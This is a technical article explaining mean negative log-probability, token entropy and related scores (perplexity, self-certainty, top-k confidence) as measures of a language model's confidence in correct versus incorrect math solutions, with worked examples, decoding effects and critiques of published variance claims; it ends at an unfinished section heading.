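# Mean negative log-probability and predictive entropy as measures of model confidence in correct and incorrect reasoning

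## Token probabilities, surprisal and entropy

Mean negative log-probability and predictive entropy both summarize the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens (words or fragments of words) as it generates text. Mean negative log-probability is averaged over the tokens the model actually produced, while predictive entropy is calculated from the probabilities of every token it could have produced at each point. Researchers use both to measure confidence, taking a low value to mean that the model had little uncertainty about what to write next. A low value may not mean that the text is correct. This is convenient to test in mathematics, where an answer is usually either right or wrong.

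Suppose a model has produced five solutions to one competition problem. Three end in 204 and two in 180, nobody has the answer key, and the software has saved the probability of every token. Saving these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them to generate text. If correct solutions tend to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, a user could pick out the better solution, or decide to trust none of the five, without a second model to check the work. Otherwise, the same procedure could just as easily favor the wrong answer.

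### From tokens to the probability of a solution

A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. Common words often have their own token, while longer or rarer words are split into several. The model uses the problem and the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which yields positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers are the next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token comes next, given the text so far.

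Some of these distributions have little to do with mathematics. Once a model has written "hypot", the rest of "hypotenuse" is nearly certain. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that in five reasoning models, the later pieces of a word had more concentrated distributions, on average, than the first piece. Any average over a whole solution therefore includes many tokens that only complete the spelling of a word.

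A trace is one sampled solution, with its reasoning and its final answer. Its probability follows from the product rule. Write $x$ for the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the trace, and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each factor depends on all the preceding tokens, including any mistakes. Suppose a trace contains the false line 12 × 13 = 166. When the model states its answer a few lines later, "166" may have a probability close to one because it is consistent with that line. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the likelihood of a sequence from the probability that its answer is correct. The product above is only the probability of that exact string of tokens, and it is minuscule for any solution of realistic length. A trace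 of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10<sup>−46</sup>, and one half as long has a probability of about 10<sup>−23</sup>, so the raw product mostly reflects length.

A decoding method uses the next-token distribution to choose the next token. A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is enough to illustrate the common decoding methods.

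- **Sampling** draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces a special end token. Token C would turn up one time in ten.
- **Temperature** is a number that divides the logits before softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution: at 0.5, the toy probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.
- **Top-p truncation**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, then rescales them. With p at 0.8, C drops out and A and B get 0.67 and 0.33.
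- **Greedy decoding** always takes the likeliest token, here A, so it yields one solution per problem instead of a varied set.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p truncation because a large vocabulary has a long tail of tens of thousands of poor candidates. Each is improbable, but sampling picks one of them often enough to make a text incoherent.

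### Surprisal belongs to the draw, entropy to the position

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$s_t = -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisals of the tokens in a trace add up to the negative logarithm of the trace's total probability. Some commercial interfaces report the logarithm of the probability, called a "logprob", instead of the surprisal. Exponentiating a logprob gives back the probability (*Certain but not Probable?*, 2025).

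Token entropy is the expected surprisal at a position, before anyone knows which token the draw will produce. It weights the surprisal of every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$ by that token's probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For the toy distribution this is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.898 nats.

| Token drawn | Probability | Surprisal of the token (nats) | Entropy of the position (nats) |
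|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.898 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.898 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.898 |

The entropy is the same in every row because it describes the whole distribution, while the surprisal depends on which token is drawn. No row has a surprisal equal to the entropy, and the most likely token has a surprisal well below it. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.099 nats.

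Averaging over a trace gives the two scores that this subject is about. Mean negative log-probability, or mean NLL, is the average surprisal of the tokens in the trace:

$$\text{mean NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Mean token entropy is the average of $H_t$ over the same positions:

$$\text{mean token entropy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t.$$

"Predictive entropy" means mean token entropy from here on. Other authors use the phrase for the entropy of the distribution over complete outputs (sequence entropy) or over final answers (answer entropy).

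Perplexity is the exponential of mean NLL. A perplexity of 3 means that the average surprisal equals that of a fair choice among three tokens. Ma and colleagues use the reciprocal of perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. All three measures rank traces by confidence in the same order, so a ranking result for one also holds for the others.

Two three-token traces can have the same mean token entropy but different mean NLLs. Assume, for simplicity, that the toy distribution recurs at each position. The trace A, A, A has probability 0.216, a mean NLL of 0.511 and a perplexity of 1.67. The trace A, A, C has probability 0.036, a mean NLL of 1.108 and a perplexity of 3.03. Mean token entropy is 0.898 for both. In real traces, a different token changes the context and every later distribution, so mean entropy can change too.

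Values for real solutions tend to be lower than in the toy case, because models put nearly all the probability on one token at many positions. *REWIND* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty reasoning during generation, reports that mean token entropy averaged 0.177 for correct responses and about twice as high, 0.371, for incorrect ones.

A high value at a single position is much weaker evidence. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reason over images and text, and found that high token entropy often reflects a passing ambiguity over punctuation or a function word, while a "but" or "however" that marks a real turn in the argument can have very low entropy. Correct solutions contained fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems but more on hard problems, which suggests that solving a hard problem involves some uncertainty.

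### Benchmarks, grading and flawed reasoning

Comparing these scores with correctness requires labelling each trace as correct or incorrect, usually by extracting the final answer and matching it against a reference. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell et al., 2026), for example, takes the last number in the response. It requires an exact match for grade-school problems with whole-number answers and allows an error of about 1% for finance and engineering problems. When answers can take several equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, grading requires equivalence rules or another language model as judge.

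Three benchmarks recur in this literature.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem.

MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, which contains 12,500 problems from high school competitions. According to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), the problems span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and a normalization step puts answers into a standard form so that they can be graded by exact match. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* is 99.4%, for OpenAI's GPT-5. That leaves about three wrong answers in 500, far too few to compare correct and incorrect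 solutions, so a useful experiment needs a weaker model or harder problems.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for students who did very well in an earlier round. The MAA, which runs it, sets two versions a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are integers from 0 to 999. This format makes grading easy and lucky guesses rare. But a full year of AIME has only 30 problems, so results can vary a good deal from one year's set to the next.

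Some solutions reach the right final answer through flawed reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such "false positives" across many models, datasets and decoding methods. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted them into six types. One is numerical coincidence, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Another is an error that does not affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of x = 5 when only the absolute value is needed. "Miracle steps" are correct expressions that appear after confused work that does not lead to them.

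Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems, chosen because every correct answer from their small baseline model had rested on flawed reasoning. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. Because of how the problems were chosen, the rates on an ordinary benchmark are probably lower.

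The labels complicate the study of confidence because most experiments count a trace as correct if its answer matches, regardless of its reasoning. If a trace reached the right answer by luck and had low token probabilities at a bad step, the evaluation would count those low probabilities against the confidence score.

### Ranking traces and choosing among them

The standard measure of how well a score separates correct from incorrect traces is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Its meaning is simpler than its name. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a more confident score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. If $S^+$ is the confidence score of a random correct trace and $S^-$ that of a random incorrect one,

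$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

Lower mean NLL and lower mean token entropy count as more confident, so the AUROC for these measures is the fraction of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct trace has the lower value, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct traces have mean NLLs of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and two incorrect ones have 0.35 and 0.50. The correct trace has the lower value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

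A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the measure ranks a correct and an incorrect answer in the wrong order more often than in the right one. Mondorf and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.48 for the perplexity of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on three sets of word problems. Entropy was barely better than guessing on these problems, at 0.51 to 0.53. In *REWIND*, by contrast, mean token entropy reached 0.746. The models and problems differ, so the two results do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim about what token probabilities reveal.

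AUROC measures how well a score ranks solutions, but a user with five solutions wants one answer. Two common ways to choose it are majority voting and best-of-N selection. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced majority voting as "self-consistency". It returns the final answer that the most traces share, so in the example at the start it returns 204 regardless of the token probabilities. Best-of-N selection scores each of N traces and returns the answer from the best-scoring trace, so it could return 180. The score may be mean NLL or entropy, or it may come from a separate model. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to rank 100 solutions per problem. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions and then declined. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores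 highly.

Token probabilities can also be used to weight each trace's vote. Wang and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with Google's PaLM-540B. Plain majority voting over 40 traces got 74.4% of problems right, against 56.5% for a single greedy solution. Weighting each vote by the geometric mean of the trace's token probabilities gave 74.1%, and weighting by their raw product gave 59.9%. The geometric means were so close together that the weights hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish well between its correct and wrong solutions, though PaLM-540B dates from 2022.

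The outcome of a vote is still a poor guide to the quality of the confidence score behind it. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five traces. Four share the same wrong answer with a confidence of 1 each, and one has the right answer with a confidence of 2. The score ranks the traces perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and best-of-N picks the right answer, but the weighted vote picks the wrong one by 4 to 2.

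All five of those traces answer the same problem, so this is a within-question comparison, which ranks correct against incorrect traces for one problem at a time. An across-question comparison ranks different problems, or single answers to different problems, by confidence. A score can be good for one comparison and useless for the other. Zhou and colleagues construct a two-question example where the AUROC is 0.9 over all the traces together but 0.5 within each question.

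## What mean negative log-probability estimates, and when it matches entropy

Mean NLL and mean token entropy have a separate value for each solution, so they can rank several solutions to the same problem. Researchers also use "predictive entropy" to mean sequence entropy or answer entropy, which have only one value per problem. These can help separate easy problems from hard ones, but they cannot rank solutions to the same problem.

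### Three quantities called predictive entropy

Mean token entropy requires one trace and a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position, while mean NLL needs only one probability per position. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, say the sum is prohibitive for long outputs and that memory is the bottleneck. For a trace of 2,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, computing entropy uses 200 million probabilities.

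The extra arithmetic is less of a burden. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) analyzes a similar sum over the vocabulary and points out that the model must score every token in the vocabulary anyway, which takes more computation than the sum. Software can also avoid the memory problem by computing each position's entropy during generation and then discarding the distribution.

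Sequence entropy describes the model's distribution over all the complete outputs it could write for the problem $x$:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x) \ln P(y \mid x).$$

There are far too many possible outputs to add up, so researchers sample $M$ of them and average their negative log-probabilities:

$$\hat H(Y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln P(y^{(i)} \mid x).$$

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) credits this estimator to Malinin and Gales (2021) and Kuhn and colleagues (2023). It requires $M$ complete traces instead of one. A common variant divides each trace's negative log-probability by the trace's length before averaging.

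Answer entropy ignores the reasoning. It adds up the probabilities of all the outputs that end in the same answer $a$, and takes the entropy of the result:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ ending in } a} P(y \mid x), \qquad H(A \mid x) = -\sum_{a} P(a \mid x) \ln P(a \mid x).$$

In practice, the share of sampled traces that end in each answer serves as the estimate of $P(a \mid x)$. If three traces end in 204 and two in 180, the estimated entropy is 0.673 nats. This method also requires $M$ traces, but no token probabilities.

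Semantic entropy extends the idea to answers in free text. A second model judges which outputs mean the same thing by checking whether each implies the other. The outputs then form clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$. The version that Goloburda and colleagues use is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_k|}{M} \ln \hat p_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \sum_{y \in C_k} P(y \mid x).$$

This formula suits short answers better than long solutions. A few sampled 1,000-token traces cover almost none of an answer's total probability, so $\hat p_k$ would mostly reflect the most probable sampled trace in the cluster, often a short one. For mathematics, counting how often each final answer appears is simpler and safer.

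Sequence entropy can be much larger than answer entropy. Suppose a model always answers 204 but has 100 equally likely ways of writing the solution. Its answer entropy is zero, while its sequence entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Goloburda and colleagues compared these measures on 539 factual questions, each with one right answer, which five models answered in a single sentence. They scored each measure by how much the quality of the remaining answers improved as they discarded the least confident ones, with 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. Mean token entropy scored 0.593, semantic entropy 0.589, sequence entropy 0.587 and perplexity 0.556. When they reworded the questions to allow several right answers, such as naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, the scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.43. A model can know the subject well and still divide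 its probability among several good answers. Mathematical solutions pose a similar problem, because one right answer usually has many valid derivations.

### Surprisal equals entropy on average

The expected surprisal at one position in a trace, given the text before it, is by definition the token entropy, so $\mathbb{E}[s_t \mid x, y_{<t}] = H_t$. The difference between the token's surprisal and the position's entropy is $Z_t = s_t - H_t$. For the toy distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $Z_t$ is −0.387 if the model draws A, +0.306 if it draws B and +1.405 if it draws C. These values sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

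The same holds after any preceding text, so $Z_t$ also averages zero over all the texts the model might have written up to that point. Adding up the positions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t s_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t H_t\right].$$

Yang and colleagues handle traces of different lengths by treating a shorter trace as if the model kept producing the end token with probability 1. These extra tokens have zero surprisal and zero entropy, so they add nothing to either sum.

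The summed surprisal of a trace is $-\ln P(y \mid x)$, and the average of that over all outputs is the sequence entropy. This yields the chain rule for entropy:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t H_t\right].$$

The summed NLL and the summed token entropy of one trace are thus both unbiased estimates of sequence entropy, meaning that each would equal it on average over many sampled traces.

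The chain rule also lets us estimate how little of the sequence entropy concerns the final answer. At 0.2 nats per token, close to the average for correct responses in *REWIND*, solutions of about 1,000 tokens have a sequence entropy of around 200 nats. An AIME answer has 1,000 possible values, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Nearly all the remaining entropy is uncertainty about how the model words and arranges its reasoning.

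The derivation requires the model to sample its tokens from the same distribution used to compute the scores. Greedy decoding violates this condition. With the toy distribution, it always picks A, which gives a mean surprisal of 0.511, while the entropy is 0.898. Temperature and top-p truncation also violate the condition unless the scores use the adjusted probabilities.

### How quickly the gap closes in one trace

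Equality on average would allow the two scores to differ widely on any particular trace. In a long trace, they rarely do. Yang and colleagues present a theorem to this effect, with a simplified version of a 2024 proof by Mudireddy and colleagues. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, as the length $n$ grows,

$$\Pr\left(\left|-\frac{1}{n}\ln P(y_{1:n} \mid x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t\right| < \epsilon\right) \to 1.$$

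The quantity between the bars is mean NLL minus mean token entropy, which is the average of the $Z_t$. Differences at separate positions are uncorrelated because, by the time the model reaches position 50, for example, the difference at position 10 is fixed and the difference at position 50 still averages zero. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances. If no single variance exceeds $C$, the variance of the average is at most $C/n$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, then shows that the probability of a gap of at least $\epsilon$ is at most $C/(n\epsilon^2)$.

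Suppose the surprisal at each position has a variance of 0.5 around the entropy. (For the toy distribution, the variance is 0.32.) The standard deviation of the gap between mean NLL and mean entropy over $n$ tokens is then $\sqrt{0.5/n}$, which is 0.16 nats at 20 tokens, 0.05 at 200 and 0.016 at 2,000. The sums don't converge, because the standard deviation of the gap between summed NLL and summed entropy grows from 3.2 nats at 20 tokens to 32 at 2,000.

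Whether a gap of this size matters depends on how much the traces' scores differ. In *REWIND*, the averages for correct and incorrect responses were 0.194 nats apart. A random gap of 0.16 nats in a 20-token answer could easily hide a difference that large. A gap of 0.016 nats could not, though it could still change the order of two long traces whose scores are a few hundredths of a nat apart.

The constant $C$ in the published proof is too loose to give such figures. Yang and colleagues bound the variance by noting that computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a log-probability cannot be arbitrarily large in magnitude. If its magnitude is at most 32, one of their examples, then $C$ is 4,096. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the inequality then gives no guarantee for traces of 409,600 tokens or fewer. If the variance is instead 0.5, the chance of a gap that large is at most 2.5%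 at 2,000 tokens. The theorem shows that the gap closes, but estimating its size at a given length requires measuring the variance.

Yang and colleagues also checked the result with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets. Mean NLL closely followed mean token entropy as outputs got longer, and the standard deviation of mean NLL dropped sharply within about the first 10 tokens. Their tasks included exam questions, news and stories, but no set of competition problems.

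The theorem links a trace's mean NLL to the entropy along that same trace, which may differ from the average for the problem. For example, if a model's first token commits it, with equal probability, to a routine method with 0.1 nats of entropy per token or to an exploratory one with 0.5, every long trace will have a mean NLL near 0.1 or 0.5 rather than near the average of 0.3. A classical result, the asymptotic equipartition property, rules out such a split for sources that are stationary (with the same statistics at every position) and ergodic (so that one long output is representative of all the others). Language models are neither, as Yang and colleagues note. The variation between traces is useful for a confidence score, because a score that converged to the same value for every solution could not rank them.

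Their paper mainly uses the theorem to estimate the "branching factor", the exponential of the entropy per token, which can be read as the effective number of choices for the next token. They computed entropy exactly for short outputs and substituted NLL for long ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model trained to reason at length, had a branching factor of only 1.23 on science and mathematics exam questions at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9.

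### An example where entropy is noisier

Token entropy averages over the possible tokens at each position, which sometimes, but not always, makes it a less noisy estimate of sequence entropy than NLL. For example, if the toy distribution recurs at three positions whatever the model writes, summed token entropy is always 2.69 nats, while summed NLL ranges from 1.53 for A, A, A to 6.91 for C, C, C.

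The opposite can happen when an early token affects what comes later. Suppose a model's first token is *a* with probability 1/3 or *b* with probability 2/3. Token *a* ends the output. After *b*, the model adds either *c* or *d*, with equal probability, and stops. The three possible outputs each have probability 1/3.

| Output | Summed NLL | Summed token entropy | Mean NLL | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
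| *a* | 1.099 | 0.637 | 1.099 | 0.637 |
| *b*, *c* | 1.099 | 1.330 | 0.549 | 0.665 |
| *b*, *d* | 1.099 | 1.330 | 0.549 | 0.665 |
| Average over outputs | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.732 | 0.655 |

Every output has probability 1/3, so summed NLL is always ln 3, or 1.099 nats. This equals the sequence entropy, so one sample is enough to find it. Summed token entropy is 0.637 when the output stops at *a* and 1.330 when it continues, because the second position adds 0.693. The average over outputs is 1.099, consistent with the derivation, but no single output has that value.

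This happens because, in summed NLL, differences in surprise at the first position cancel differences in entropy at the second. Drawing *a* is 0.462 nats more surprising than average and leaves no further choice, while drawing *b* is 0.231 nats less surprising than average and leads to another choice. Token entropy leaves out the surprise of the draw, so the difference in entropy at the second position remains.

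The summed NLLs and summed token entropies both average 1.099, but after each sum is divided by output length, the NLLs average 0.732 and the entropies 0.655. The gap arises because output *a*, whose NLL exceeds its entropy, is also the shortest, so dividing by length gives that excess more weight. The model also appears more confident in the two longer outputs than in *a* by mean NLL, but slightly less confident by mean token entropy.

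Dividing the average total by the average length, 5/3 tokens, gives 0.659 for both measures. But the length-normalized estimator that Goloburda and colleagues describe divides each trace's total by that trace's own length. The practical estimator of Yang and colleagues does the same, although their derivation assumes a fixed length. The mismatch is small if all the traces are long, since it cannot exceed the typical gap between the two means, but it can be substantial for answers of a few tokens.

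### Claims about lower variance

The three-output example contradicts a guarantee in two recent papers. Both use Rao-Blackwellization, a standard method that replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the information. This never increases the variance of a single quantity. Replacing the surprisal at one position with the token entropy is an example of this method, because the entropy is the average surprisal given the preceding text. The guarantee does not extend to a sum of such replacements, because each position uses a different preceding text and the replacements change how the positions vary together.

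In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) present a decoding method that estimates the entropy of the next several tokens from a few sampled continuations. They argue from the law of total variance that summed token entropies vary less than summed NLLs unless the entropies are constant. But that law requires the same information to be held fixed for the whole sum. They hold fixed all the next-token distributions along the sampled path, and those distributions can reveal which tokens the model drew. In the example, the distribution at the second position shows whether the first token was *a* or *b*. Given the first token, the average summed NLL is 1.099 in either case, which differs from the summed token entropy.

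Amini and colleagues make the same claim for KL divergence, which measures how far one model's distribution is from another's. Developers often use it during training to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. Their proof wrongly treats the steps of one trace as though they came from independent traces, which discards the correlations between steps. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the Rao-Blackwellized estimate is either 0.144 or 1.242 nats, with equal probability. The best weight for the Rao-Blackwell correction in this example is zero, so the plain average of sampled log-probability ratios is the better estimate.

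The technique still often works. Amini and colleagues tested it on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to write positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* reproduces a similar reduction and improves on it by fitting the weight of the correction to the data instead of fixing it at 1. But *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which needed the gradient of a KL divergence for training, reports no measurable gain. Token entropy is probably the less noisy estimate in most practical cases, but this needs to be measured.

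Low variance is useful only for estimating sequence entropy. Choosing among solutions to the same problem requires a score that differs between them. In the three-output example, summed NLL is the same for every output, so it estimates sequence entropy exactly but cannot rank the outputs.

### Does a small sample underestimate entropy?

Yang and colleagues warn against estimating entropy by averaging the negative log-probabilities (NLLs) of sampled tokens, which they say "systematically underestimates entropy" when the sample is small. This conflicts with the expectation identity, under which the expected value of a sampled trace's summed NLL is the sequence entropy. An average over four traces therefore has the same expected value as an average over 64. The warning also conflicts with their own method, which averages the NLLs of sampled traces whenever the outputs are long.

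Their evidence is an experiment in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, after seeing five worked examples. They estimated the entropy of its responses from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, and the estimate rose with each increase in sample size. They do not give a formula for the estimator.

A "plug-in" estimator computes entropy from how often each output occurs in the sample, ignoring the model's probabilities. With $M$ samples, the estimate cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 1.39 nats for 4 samples and 4.16 for 64. Long solutions almost never repeat word for word, so the estimate would almost always equal this limit and rise with $M$, even if the true entropy were 200 nats. The estimator is also biased in the three-output example. Two samples match a third of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and otherwise give $\ln 2$. The average estimate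 is 0.462 nats, less than half the true 1.099, while exact NLLs give 1.099 every time.

The warning has some merit if it refers to a typical sample rather than the average over many samples. Suppose a model writes one output 99% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among 10,000 others. Its sequence entropy is 0.148 nats. Four samples will all be the common output 96% of the time, and the average NLL is then only 0.010. In the other 4% of cases, the estimate is at least 3.46. The estimator is unbiased, but a single estimate from four samples will usually be far too low. With more samples, a rare output is more likely to appear, so typical estimates tend to rise.

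### Measures that look alike

Two other confidence scores also average negative logarithms of token probabilities, and it is easy to mistake them for mean NLL. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, use top-k token confidence, which they take from an earlier method called DeepConf. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest tokens at a position, it is

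$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_{(j)}.$$

They set $k$ to 20 and state that the score is not the NLL of the sampled token. A higher value means more confidence. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other candidates have very little, so their negative log-probabilities are large and raise the average.

Self-certainty extends the average to the whole vocabulary. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it for a trace as

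$$-\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v \in V} \ln\bigl(|V|\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

At each position, this is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the next-token distribution, with the average taken under the uniform distribution. Leaving out the factor $|V|$ inside the logarithm adds the constant $\ln |V|$ to every score, so rankings do not change.

The table compares the measures on a sharply peaked distribution and on the toy distribution, treating the three tokens as the entire vocabulary.

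| Measure at one position (nats) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | More confident when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, if the model draws the likeliest token | 0.020 | 0.511 | Lower |
| Surprisal, if it draws the last token | 4.605 | 2.303 | Lower |
| Token entropy | 0.112 | 0.898 | Lower |
| Top-k token confidence, k = 3 | 3.08 | 1.34 | Higher |
| Self-certainty | 1.98 | 0.24 | Higher |

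Top-k confidence and self-certainty are higher for the peaked distribution, while entropy is lower. A program that selects the trace with the lowest score would therefore choose the least confident trace if it used top-k confidence instead of mean NLL. If the model draws the last token, surprisal is also higher for the peaked distribution.

Top-k confidence and entropy weight tokens differently, so reversing the sign of one does not give the other. Entropy weights each token's negative logarithm by its probability, so unlikely tokens count for little, while top-k confidence weights all $k$ candidates equally. For example, the distribution (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has lower entropy than (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), at 0.394 against 0.680, and so is more confident by that measure. But the second distribution has higher top-k confidence, at 2.78 against 2.03, solely because its third token is so improbable.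 Unlikely tokens have even more influence on self-certainty. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the ten most likely tokens together receive 0.01% of the weight in its average.

This dependence on unlikely tokens can be useful. Kang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems of the second-highest difficulty. Correct responses had higher self-certainty on average than incorrect ones. Perplexity did not clearly separate the two, and it tended to indicate higher confidence in responses that never reached an answer.

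## Recording the numbers: decoding settings, missing probabilities and the scoring model

Mean NLL and mean token entropy agree on average only if the model samples tokens from the same distribution used to compute them. An evaluator can easily break this condition by choosing a low temperature, relying on a software default, or scoring the text with a different model. The resulting gap is systematic, so it does not shrink as traces get longer.

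### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C the toy probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the evaluator samples at temperature 0.5. The tokens are drawn from the processed distribution, here about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which includes the effects of temperature, truncation and any other adjustments. It should be kept separate from the raw distribution, which comes from the model's unadjusted logits.

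Temperature does not change the raw distribution, so its entropy is still 0.898 nats. But the model now draws A more often, and A has the lowest surprisal. The expected raw surprisal is therefore lower:

$$0.7826 \times 0.5108 + 0.1957 \times 1.2040 + 0.0217 \times 2.3026 = 0.685.$$

The entropy of the processed distribution is even lower, at 0.594. If the evaluator also computes surprisal from that distribution, the expected surprisal again equals the entropy.

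| Decoding | Raw entropy | Expected raw surprisal | Processed entropy (equals expected processed surprisal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.898 | 1.088 | 1.038 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.898 | 0.742 | 0.637 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.898 | 0.685 | 0.594 |
| Greedy | 0.898 | 0.511 | 0 |

The gap of 0.213 nats at temperature 0.5 is larger than the difference of 0.194 between correct and incorrect responses in *REWIND*. If the toy distribution recurred throughout a trace, the gap would be about the same after 2,000 tokens as after 20. For temperatures $T$ near 1, raw entropy exceeds expected raw surprisal by roughly $(1/T - 1)$ times the variance of surprisal at that position, so the gap depends on the problem and the text so far, and an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a constant.

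Top-p truncation affects surprisal more simply, because rescaling lowers the surprisal of every surviving token by the same amount, $-\ln m$, where $m$ is the total probability of the surviving tokens before rescaling. In the toy case, A and B total 0.9, so the reduction is 0.105 nats. Since $m$ is at least $p$, raw and processed surprisal differ by at most $-\ln p$, which is 0.105 for top-p 0.9 and 0.051 for top-p 0.95. The change in entropy has no such limit, because truncation removes every unlikely token at once.

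With greedy decoding, the surprisal at each position is

$$-\ln \max_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The surprisal of the most likely token is the min-entropy of the distribution. It never exceeds the Shannon entropy, which is the probability-weighted average of all the tokens' surprisals, because the most likely token has the smallest surprisal. The two entropies are equal only when all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely.

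The inequality holds at every position, so the mean NLL of a greedy trace cannot exceed its mean token entropy. An evaluator therefore learns nothing about the model from finding that greedy solutions have lower NLL than entropy. Greedy NLL also does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, greedy NLL is 0.693 nats whether the rest belongs to one other token or to ten tokens with 0.05 each. The entropy is 0.693 nats in the first case and 1.844 in the second.

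Processed probabilities are useless for measuring confidence in greedy traces. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's processed probability approaches 1, so surprisal and entropy approach zero for every trace, whether correct or incorrect.

### Which probabilities the software returns

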